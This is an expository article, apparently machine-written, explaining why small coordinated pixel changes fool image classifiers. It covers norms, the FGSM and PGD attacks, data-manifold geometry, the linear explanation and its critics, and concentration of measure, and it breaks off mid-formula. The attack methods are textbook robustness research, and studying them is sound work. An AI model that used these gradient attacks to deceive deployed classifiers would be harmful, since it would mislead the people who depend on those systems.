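# Why small coordinated input changes push high-dimensional models off the data manifold

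## Adversarial examples, distances and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In the usual case, a model correctly names the object in a photograph, an attacker makes some pixels a little brighter and others a little darker, and the model then names something else, often with high confidence, while a person sees the same picture. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) lists similar attacks on malware detectors, speech recognisers and reinforcement-learning agents, but most of the research and most of the explanations concern images.

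Some of the competing explanations for adversarial examples start from the number of values in an input, and others from the shape of the region where natural images lie. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) reviewed these explanations more than twelve years after the discovery of adversarial examples and found no consensus on why the examples exist.

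### Images as points

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, with three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has 150,528 values per image at the common size of 224 by 224. If each value has its own axis, an image is a point in a space of 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions. Each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), so every possible picture of a given size, including every pattern of television static, lies in a cube with that many dimensions.

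A classifier is a function from that cube to a set of labels. A neural network computes a probability for each class and outputs the most probable one. The probability it gives that class is its confidence. The decision boundary consists of the points where the top two classes tie and the output switches from one to the other. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The rate at which the loss changes can be calculated for each input value as well as for each weight. The rates for the 3,072 input values form a vector called the input gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

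The vector of changes that an attacker adds to an image is the perturbation. Its size depends on the norm, that is, on the rule for measuring length. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the L1 norm is the sum of all the changes with their signs ignored. The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest size allowed. For CIFAR-10 the most common budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. The three norms treat such a change very differently:

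| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One value goes from 0 to 1, the rest stay put | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
| Every value of an ImageNet image moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 4,722 |

The number of values has no effect on distance in the L∞ norm but a large effect in the other two norms, where a change too small to see in any one pixel can still add up to a fair distance. For comparison, two points picked at random in the CIFAR-10 cube are about 22.6 apart in the L2 norm, roughly thirteen times the length of a full-budget perturbation. None of these norms measures what people notice, and Serban and colleagues treat the choice of a better one as an open question.

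### How an attack searches

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) by Madry and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient there, and move every value a small distance α up or down, whichever raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and return to step 2.

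In symbols, with x for the image, y for its correct label, J for the loss and Π for the return to the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) )

The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of length ε, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps from random starting points. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), these differences make PGD much more effective, especially against models trained to resist attack.

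A failed attack does not prove that an image is safe, since a better attack might succeed. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. One standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when not under attack, but its robust accuracy is 0% under attack with a budget of 8/255.

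### The 2013 discovery and the pocket hypothesis

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the messages, but researchers were surprised in 2013 by how little an attacker had to change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image and a wrong label of their choice, they searched for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that made the network give that label. They found one for every image they tried, both on small networks that read handwritten digits and on large photograph classifiers. AlexNet, the leading ImageNet network of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

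Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) came to the problem independently, from computer security, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, originally published in 2013. They asked whether malware hidden in PDF files could evade a detector. Their method lowers the detector's score by gradient descent and moves the sample back whenever it exceeds a maximum distance from the original, the same procedure later used in PGD.

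Szegedy and colleagues also compared their perturbations with random noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. So the damage depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

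They tentatively explained adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" scattered through the input space, much like the rational numbers among the reals. Rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, yet a real number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational. If errors were scattered in the same way, a network could do well on every test set, because natural images and random noise would practically never land on an error, while a deliberate search could find one next to any image.

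The picture of isolated specks of error fits the noise experiment but does not easily explain another result in the same paper. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They took perturbations made for a network trained on one half, enlarged them to a size of 0.1, and applied them to a network trained on the other half. The second network misclassified 43% of the altered digits, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size. A perturbation that fools a model it was not made for is said to transfer. Isolated specks could explain transfer only if they sat in the same places in two separately trained networks.

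Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this objection a year later and tested it directly by moving an image along a straight line in the FGSM direction and recording the network's output at each distance. Past a certain distance, the output was wrong and stayed wrong over a wide stretch of the line, so the errors fill broad, connected regions. This rules out the comparison with the rational numbers, but part of the original guess still holds, since natural images and ordinary noise rarely reach those regions.

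### The data manifold

The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space of pixel values. A manifold is a curved surface, of any dimension, that looks flat from close up. The Earth's surface, for example, sits in three-dimensional space but is two-dimensional, since latitude and longitude are enough to fix a position on it. The dimension of the image manifold corresponds roughly to the number of things that can vary independently in a scene, such as pose or lighting.

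Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the manifold hypothesis controversial and repeat two observations in its favour. Pixels drawn at random almost never form a meaningful picture, so natural images must occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Slightly changing a natural image's contrast or brightness gives a nearby image that is also natural, so the occupied part is locally connected, though it may consist of several separate pieces. Brown and colleagues, in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), found evidence that different classes lie on separate manifolds, each with its own dimension.

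The codimension of a manifold is the number of input dimensions minus the number of manifold dimensions. For example, a thread hanging in a room has dimension one and codimension two. To find the codimension for a class of images, researchers in this field have to estimate the manifold's dimension from a finite sample, and they mostly use two methods.

The participation ratio starts from the covariance matrix of the sample. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. The estimate is

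(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the data vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the result is k. If they vary in two directions, one with nine times the variance of the other, the result is 100/82, or about 1.2, so weak directions hardly count. The method also does not account for curvature. Points spread evenly around a circle give 2, although a single angle locates each of them.

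*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) presents the two-nearest-neighbour estimate. For each image, the method divides the distance to its second-nearest neighbour in the sample by the distance to its nearest. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius, so this ratio exceeds a value m with probability m⁻ᵈ, provided the density is roughly constant nearby. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases. In a plane that happens in a quarter of cases, and in 20 dimensions about once in a million. The method sorts the observed ratios and finds the d that fits them best. For 598 pictures of a face under different poses and lighting, each with 4,096 pixel values, the estimate was 3.5, and the accepted dimension is 3.

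Salvatore and colleagues obtained a participation ratio of about 10 and a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of 20 to 24 for the natural images of a single CIFAR-10 class. The participation ratio is probably lower because a few directions hold most of the variance. Pope and colleagues used a related estimator that uses more neighbours, and got 13 to 26 for all of CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on the number of neighbours. They checked it on artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, so the dimension could not exceed ten, and the estimates settled around ten. They also reported that the two-nearest-neighbour method gave unreasonable values on some of their images, and *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a set of low-light photographs, found it unstable at some light levels.

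So the exact figures are not very reliable, but this hardly affects the codimension. Whether a CIFAR-10 class has 10 dimensions or 26, its codimension in the 3,072-dimensional input space is more than 3,000.

The data manifold is an idealisation. Camera sensors add noise, and rounding to 255 steps shifts every value a little, so real images form a layer with some thickness. Facco and colleagues show how such thickness affects estimates of dimension, using points on a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimated dimension is 2 with a moderate number of points, when neighbours are far apart compared with the noise, but it rises with many more points, as neighbours become closer together than the noise is wide. A point slightly off the surface may still lie inside the layer, so being "off the manifold" is a matter of degree.

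### Along the manifold and away from it

Suppose the space has only two dimensions and the data lie on a straight line with direction (0.8, 0.6). The perpendicular direction is (−0.6, 0.8). The perturbation (1, 2) equals 2 × (0.8, 0.6) plus 1 × (−0.6, 0.8), so it moves a point two units along the line and one unit away from it. These are its on-manifold and off-manifold components. On a curved manifold, the line is replaced by the tangent space, the flat surface that touches the manifold at the image, and the split is accurate as long as the perturbation is short compared with the manifold's radius of curvature. A CIFAR-10 perturbation has about 20 directions available along the manifold and about 3,050 away from it. According to *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated pictures, mild edits that preserve the statistics of natural images move a picture mostly along the manifold, while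 pixelation and strong blur push it mostly off.

Explanations of adversarial examples often conflate distinct claims. One is that thousands of small changes, each too slight to matter alone, add up to a large change in the model's output. This claim concerns the model's arithmetic and could hold even if natural images filled the whole cube of possible pixel values. Another is that the changes move the input off the data manifold. This is a geometric claim, which could be tested without the model by comparing the off-manifold component of the change with the thickness of the data.

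The remaining, causal claim is that the model errs because the input has left the manifold. Neither of the other two claims implies this. For example, a perturbation might point almost entirely off the manifold while its small on-manifold component causes the error. Goodfellow and colleagues came close to the causal claim when they concluded that models built from linear parts behave reasonably only on a thin manifold around the training data. Biggio and colleagues had already given a reason to expect something similar, which is that training hardly constrains a classifier's output where there is almost no data.

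They concluded from this instead that empty regions are unreliable for an attacker, because a model's unconstrained output there might just as well be right. They therefore added a term to their method that pulls the altered sample back towards real examples of the class it is meant to imitate. In their tests on PDF malware detectors, according to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), attacks on neural networks had little success without the term and, when the attacker knew the model fully, a great deal with it.

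## How many small aligned changes add up to a large one

Whether thousands of small changes can add up to a large one is easiest to work out in a linear model, which is where Goodfellow and colleagues started in 2014. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents their account as the cleanest reason to think that adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

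### The arithmetic of a linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. With x for the n input values and w for the n weights, the score is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The classifier gives one label if the score is above a threshold and another if it is below. Adding a perturbation η to any image changes the score by w·η.

Suppose that no entry of η may be larger than ε. Each product wᵢηᵢ is greatest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

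ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

or ε times the L1 norm of the weights. With weights of 2, −1 and 3 and a budget of 0.1, the attacker changes the inputs by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the score rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight has the same size m, some positive and some negative. Changing one value by the usual budget of 8/255 moves the score by about 0.031m. If the sign of every change matches the sign of its weight, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.031m, or about 96m. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the score moves by about √3,072 × 0.031m, or 1.7m.

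| Input values | Matching signs | Random signs, typically | Ratio (√n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 96m | 1.7m | 55 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 4,722m | 12m | 388 |

The two perturbations have the same size in every norm, and a person could not tell them apart. They differ only in their pattern of signs, which is what "coordinated" means. This difference also explains why random noise sixteen times larger than the adversarial changes still left half of the handwritten digits correctly classified. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the corresponding ratio is √784 = 28.

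Even a partial match can move the score a lot. If 60% of the signs match and 40% do not, the score moves by a fifth of the maximum, about 19m, which is eleven times the typical effect of random signs.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a sensible classifier should ignore changes this small. An 8-bit image file discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so it cannot record a smaller difference between two images. A linear score has no such cutoff, so even these changes can affect it. A faint pattern that matches the weights can dominate the score even when the rest of the picture is much stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues called this effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in a picture.

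### From a linear score to a deep network

Deep networks consist largely of linear parts, although they are not linear overall. Each layer computes many linear scores and passes them through a simple function. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Older networks used sigmoid functions, which flatten at both ends, but designers tuned the networks to stay mostly in the middle, where the curve is nearly straight. Designers made both choices because near-linear networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this near-linearity also makes networks easy to attack.

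For a small enough perturbation, the loss J of any differentiable network is approximately linear:

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(x, y)

The input gradient ∇ₓJ now has the role that the weights had in the linear score, and the same reasoning gives the best perturbation:

η = ε · sign ∇ₓJ(x, y)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once, which takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step. For a linear model with two classes, it gives the most damaging perturbation within the budget. For a deep network, how well it works depends on how well the linear approximation holds over a distance of ε.

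*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states the rule for other norms. If the budget ε limits the Lp norm of the perturbation, the loss rises by ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm.

| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation | Rise in the loss |
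| --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ | Every value moves by ε, with the sign of the gradient | ε × L1 norm of the gradient |
| L2 | Proportional to the gradient | ε × L2 norm of the gradient |
| L1 | All of ε goes to the value with the largest gradient | ε × L∞ norm of the gradient |

To compare the rows, we need comparable budgets, such as the L∞, L2 and L1 norms of the same full-budget perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image (0.031, 1.74 and 96). If all the weights have size m, each row then gives 96m, ignoring the limit that pixels must stay between 0 and 1. The adding up therefore doesn't depend on which norm we choose, though it is easiest to see with L∞.

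### The evidence of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM against several kinds of model. Softmax regression is a linear classifier with one score per class. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear scores. A radial basis function (RBF) network is much less linear because each of its units responds strongly near one point of the input space and more weakly farther away.

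| Model | Data | ε | Errors under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

On MNIST, a perturbation of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this size by arguing that the digits are nearly all pure black and white and remain easy to read. A much smaller perturbation, equivalent to one brightness step out of 255 for each value, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph.

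The table supports the linear explanation in two ways. A simple linear model fails at least as badly as a deep one, so the problem doesn't require depth or complicated curvature. The RBF network also makes many mistakes, but its confidence drops sharply when it does. It is a weak classifier in any case, with an average confidence of only 60.6% on unaltered digits. The traced lines that ruled out isolated pockets of error show the linearity more directly. As an image moved along the FGSM direction, the maxout network's ten class scores changed along straight lines with a few kinks.

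Training on random noise did little to protect networks from FGSM, which is evidence against the explanation that they are merely sensitive to disturbance in general. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with either a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, or a random amount between the two. Under FGSM, these networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the digits, respectively, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The linear account predicts this difference because random noise almost never has the harmful combination of signs that aligns with the gradient.

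Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging many networks would cancel out the errors peculiar to each one. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted just one member, so the other eleven provided very little protection. They also tested a model that learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, because such a model might distinguish real inputs from fake ones. It misclassified 97.5% of the altered digits.

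### Why a perturbation for one model works on another

The ensemble's failure is a case of transfer, which the linear explanation accounts for simply. A perturbation damages a second model if it has a positive dot product with that model's gradient and is large enough. In the worked example, if only 60% of a second model's weights agree in sign with the original's, its score would still move by 19m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that two models trained on the same task should agree at least that well, because learning algorithms that generalise will produce similar weights even from different samples of the data.

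This also means that the FGSM direction is only the best of many that work. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) looks for perpendicular directions that all raise the loss. Pythagoras' theorem limits how many there can be. If each of k perpendicular directions achieves a share α of the effect of moving straight along the gradient, then kα² cannot exceed 1. A hundred perpendicular directions could therefore each achieve a tenth of the full effect, which may be enough because the full effect is 55 or 388 times that of random noise.

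Models with similar weights should make errors on the same images and give the same wrong answers. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave FGSM examples made for a maxout network to a softmax regression model and an RBF network. Softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong, and the RBF network did so in 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour causes a significant part of transfer, though not all of it.

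The RBF network predicted the same wrong digit as softmax regression 53.6% of the time, compared with the 11% expected by chance if all nine wrong digits were equally likely. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network is also partly linear. But some digits look alike, so any two classifiers that misread a 4 will often both predict 9. The gap between 54% and 85% is better evidence for the linear account.

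### The score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised a basic objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The effect of an aligned perturbation grows in proportion to n, but so does the score w·x, provided that the added pixels and weights resemble the old ones. An attacker has to overcome the score, so success depends on the ratio between the two, which does not change as n grows.

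They tested this on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and added a little noise to both versions. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each version. This type of classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small digits and about 31 for the large ones. That is a typical change of 0.16 per pixel in both cases, and the altered digits looked equally distorted. If the original argument were right, the larger digits should have been far easier to attack.

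Their other counterexample is a linear classifier with no adversarial examples at all. The images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is solid black in one class and solid white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right, and it classified new images perfectly. Following the gradient from an image with a black half turns that half mid-grey at the decision boundary and white in the opposite class, by which point the class has changed for a human viewer too.

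With 5,000 weights of size m on the right half, a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel moves the score by 157m. Going from black to mid-grey, the difference between the classes, moves it by 2,500m, so the perturbation covers only about one sixteenth of that difference. Both changes add up over the same 5,000 pixels.

Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can label reliably. A regularised SVM, which penalises large weights, tolerated the resulting errors, and its weights hardly changed. An SVM without regularisation fitted every training image, including the noise. Its weights ended up almost perpendicular (about 87 degrees) to the true difference between the classes, and its adversarial examples were barely perceptible. Both classifiers were linear and had the same 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not sufficient to produce such examples.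 The result also depends on which weights training finds. Tanay and Griffin based their theory, boundary tilting, on this observation.

They also doubted that linear models and deep networks have the same problem. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool deep networks on ImageNet are practically invisible and look like noise. The linear explanation does not by itself predict how large a perturbation has to be.

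### How weights shrink as inputs are added

The disagreement is about how the weights and the signal change as n, the number of inputs, grows. Goodfellow and colleagues held the average weight m fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that, in practice, weights get smaller as a unit gets more inputs. Standard initialization draws each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to n, so its typical size is about 1/√n. This keeps signals from exploding or vanishing as they pass through many layers.

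With weights of that size, an aligned perturbation moves the score by ε × n × 1/√n, or ε√n. For a budget of 8/255, this is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the products of weights and pixel values mostly cancel, so the unperturbed score has about the same typical size for any n. That size is about 0.2 when pixel values typically lie 0.2 from their average. The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score by about 9 times its typical size on CIFAR-10 and 61 times on ImageNet.

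| Size of weights | Relation of image to weights | Aligned perturbation | Ordinary score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | Every pixel adds to the score | Grows as n | Grows as n |
| About 1/√n | Every pixel adds to the score | Grows as √n | Grows as √n |
| About 1/√n | Signs unrelated | Grows as √n | Stays the same |

Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits and solid half-images belong in the upper rows, because the classes differ as much at each added pixel as at each original one. An untrained network belongs in the last row. The main question is where a trained network belongs, and only experiments can settle it.

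Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n growth holds very generally in untrained networks. It applies to fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer, and to convolutional networks, in which the same small filters slide across the whole image. Adding or widening layers creates more paths from a pixel to the output, but the weights along those paths become smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly. Replacing some layers with averaging makes the gradients smaller. The proof does not cover residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

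*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, in networks with random weights and infinitely wide layers, any perturbation that changes the label of a typical input must have a length at least on the order of 1/√n times the input's length, where n is the input dimension. In these networks, an attacker's advantage can therefore grow with dimension as √n, but no faster.

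### Image size in trained networks

The gradient growth that theory predicts for untrained networks has also been measured in trained ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks of very similar structure on each size. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size, but the L1 norm of the input gradient grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became more vulnerable to PGD attacks as the images grew.

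This seems to contradict the result with enlarged digits, because both experiments added pixels without adding information. The difference probably comes from how the classifiers learn. SVM training penalises the squared size of the weights, and the penalty is smallest when one weight is divided evenly among all fifty copies of a pixel. The L1 norm of the weights and the effect of an aligned perturbation then do not change. Ordinary network training does not enforce such a division. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, by a margin that grew as √n. They suggested that networks may revert to the gradient properties of their random initial weights wherever training examples do not constrain them.

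Experiments with regularisation support this reading. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained the networks on PGD examples, the dependence on image size weakened. With enough such training it disappeared and the networks behaved as if the images had their original size, though accuracy began to fall at about the same point. The growth with dimension therefore comes from the function that training produces, and the number of pixels does not make it inevitable. The same growth appeared when they shrank high-resolution ImageNet photographs instead of enlarging CIFAR-10 images.

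They also tested how well gradients explain vulnerability. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10 with different methods and strengths of regularisation, then plotted the share of images whose classification an attack could change against the average size of the gradient. The points fell almost on a single curve, regardless of the regularisation method. The attack changed each value by at most 0.5% of the range, a little over one brightness step, so the result is weaker evidence about larger changes.

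### Attacks on part of the image

Restricting an attack to only some of the directions in input space also tests the arithmetic, because the linear argument implies exactly how much weaker the attack should become.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) showed that a linear classifier with n input dimensions tolerates random noise larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √n. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this to deep networks and to perturbations that are partly random and partly adversarial. In the partly random case, the attacker searches a random k-dimensional subspace for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. For a linear classifier, this perturbation should be √(n/k) times as long as the smallest one without that restriction. When k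 = 1, the attacker has a single random direction, and the factor is √n.

"Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise" measures how much longer a perturbation must be to change a model's label when the attack is confined to a random subspace. It tests two small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two large ones for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. When the subspace had a hundredth of the input's dimensions, the theory predicted a perturbation 10 times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, and the measured averages were between 4% and 10% above that. With a quarter of the dimensions, the error was at most 1%. An attack can therefore be almost entirely random and still succeed with a modest perturbation. In one demonstration, an imperceptible pattern made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" changed the label of a photograph.

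Their proof requires the decision boundary between any two classes to be nearly flat close to the image. This is a weaker condition than requiring the network's scores to be linear, since a score can rise steeply and then level off on the way to a perfectly flat boundary. Cross-sections of the boundaries in three networks looked nearly flat, except where the regions of several classes meet.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, studied how often an attack with a fixed budget succeeds. In most of their experiments, the attacker could change only a random selection of input values. In a linear model with an L∞ budget, changing a share r of the values produces a share r of the full effect. If the attacker can change only a tenth of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, the 96m in the worked example falls to 9.6m, and restoring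 the full effect takes ten times the budget. For a general Lp budget, the full effect is multiplied by r^(1/q), with q from the dual-norm rule, so an attacker with an L2 budget needs only about three times as much.

If real networks follow this rule, the success rate should depend only on ε·r^(1/q), not on ε and r separately. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by running PGD attacks on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with many combinations of ε and r. They plotted success rate against ε for each value of r. The curves were far apart, but nearly coincided once the budgets were rescaled according to the formula. The agreement was poorer for L1 budgets, to which the derivation does not apply. Attacks on these undefended networks became substantially less successful only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the input values.

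Godfrey and colleagues considered this further support for the linear explanation. It is good evidence for how small changes combine, but weaker evidence that the networks are linear over the whole perturbation budget. PGD recalculates the gradient after each small step, so it can exploit a network that is linear only over the length of one step.

### How far the linear approximation reaches

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to test the role of linearity by weakening it. They trained small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and attacked them with FGSM. Networks with smaller weights were clearly less confident under attack, but the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly and showed no pattern. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity explains the high confidence of the errors but perhaps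 not the errors themselves. The experiment is not really enough to decide this, because smaller weights do not make a network less linear. Halving all the final scores, for example, lowers the confidence and leaves every label unchanged.

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) directly measured how far an image can move before a linear approximation fails in seven current image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into a list of features for use in other tasks. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they calculated how the features would change if the encoder were exactly linear. They then moved the image gradually in a given direction and recorded the distance at which the real change differed from the prediction by more than 10%. In random directions, the typical distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 of one brightness step, depending on the encoder.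 In the direction of greatest sensitivity, it was shorter still, at less than a tenth of a step for at least 90% of the images.

The usual CIFAR-10 budget is eight brightness steps. At a distance of about one step in the most sensitive direction, the features moved at most 18% of the distance predicted linearly. The 96m in the worked example therefore cannot be used to estimate how far a modern network's output moves under a full-budget attack.

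The linear approximation predicts the direction of the output's change much better than its size. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that shifts each picture by a single gradient-sign step, as FGSM does, changing each pixel by about a third of a brightness step. The classifier's confidence moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. This shortfall matters little to an attacker whose changes move the output hundreds of times more than random noise does.

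Their results for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a label, suggest that the classifiers are roughly linear near the decision boundary. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, jumps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats if the label has not changed. In an exactly linear classifier the first jump would always succeed. Here it succeeded for 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier, though it typically covered 66% to 94% of the required change in score. Most images needed only a few jumps. The first jump was typically about a tenth of a brightness step, so these undefended classifiers make errors at distances where the linear approximation is still fairly good. Budgets of several brightness steps are far larger than needed to fool them.

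For current networks, the linear explanation accounts for the direction of the input change and the first small part of its distance, but it does not describe the network over the whole budget. The original diagnosis that networks are too linear by design also does not fit the measurements very well, because training makes networks less linear. Training reduced the linear range of one modern convolutional encoder from 13.2 brightness steps to 0.12, and that of a transformer, which has a quite different architecture, from 6.9 to 0.16.

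## Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

In trained networks, vulnerability grew with image size under ordinary training but not under enough adversarial training. Around 2018, several groups made the stronger claim that in a space with thousands of dimensions, errors must lie close to almost every input, regardless of how the classifier works or is trained. Their argument relies only on a fact about the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, not on gradients or linearity.

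### Why almost every point lies near any large set

On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the band of points within 0.1 of the plane of the equator holds 10% of the surface. On a sphere in 500 dimensions the same band holds about 97% of the surface, and in 3,072 dimensions it holds all but about three parts in a hundred million. This happens because the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size. Any direction can serve as the pole, so in high dimensions nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, whichever equator is chosen.

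Sets much smaller than a hemisphere are also close to most points. On an ordinary sphere, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to a latitude of 78.5 degrees, and most points are far from it. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches down to 6 degrees, because there is hardly any surface further north. A typical point is near the equator, so its distance from the cap is only about 0.1 times the sphere's radius.

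According to the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, a cap has the smallest neighbourhood of all sets that cover the same share of the surface. If the set were a million scattered specks instead, at least as much of the sphere would lie within any given distance of it. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set of substantial size, a property called concentration of measure. If the inputs that a model gets wrong form such a set, nearly every input has an error nearby.

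### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a problem whose geometry they knew exactly. The inputs were points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and the model had to tell which sphere each point came from. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

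They then ran PGD, but moved the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so the search never left the data manifold. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The isoperimetric inequality limits how far away the errors can be. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

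Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

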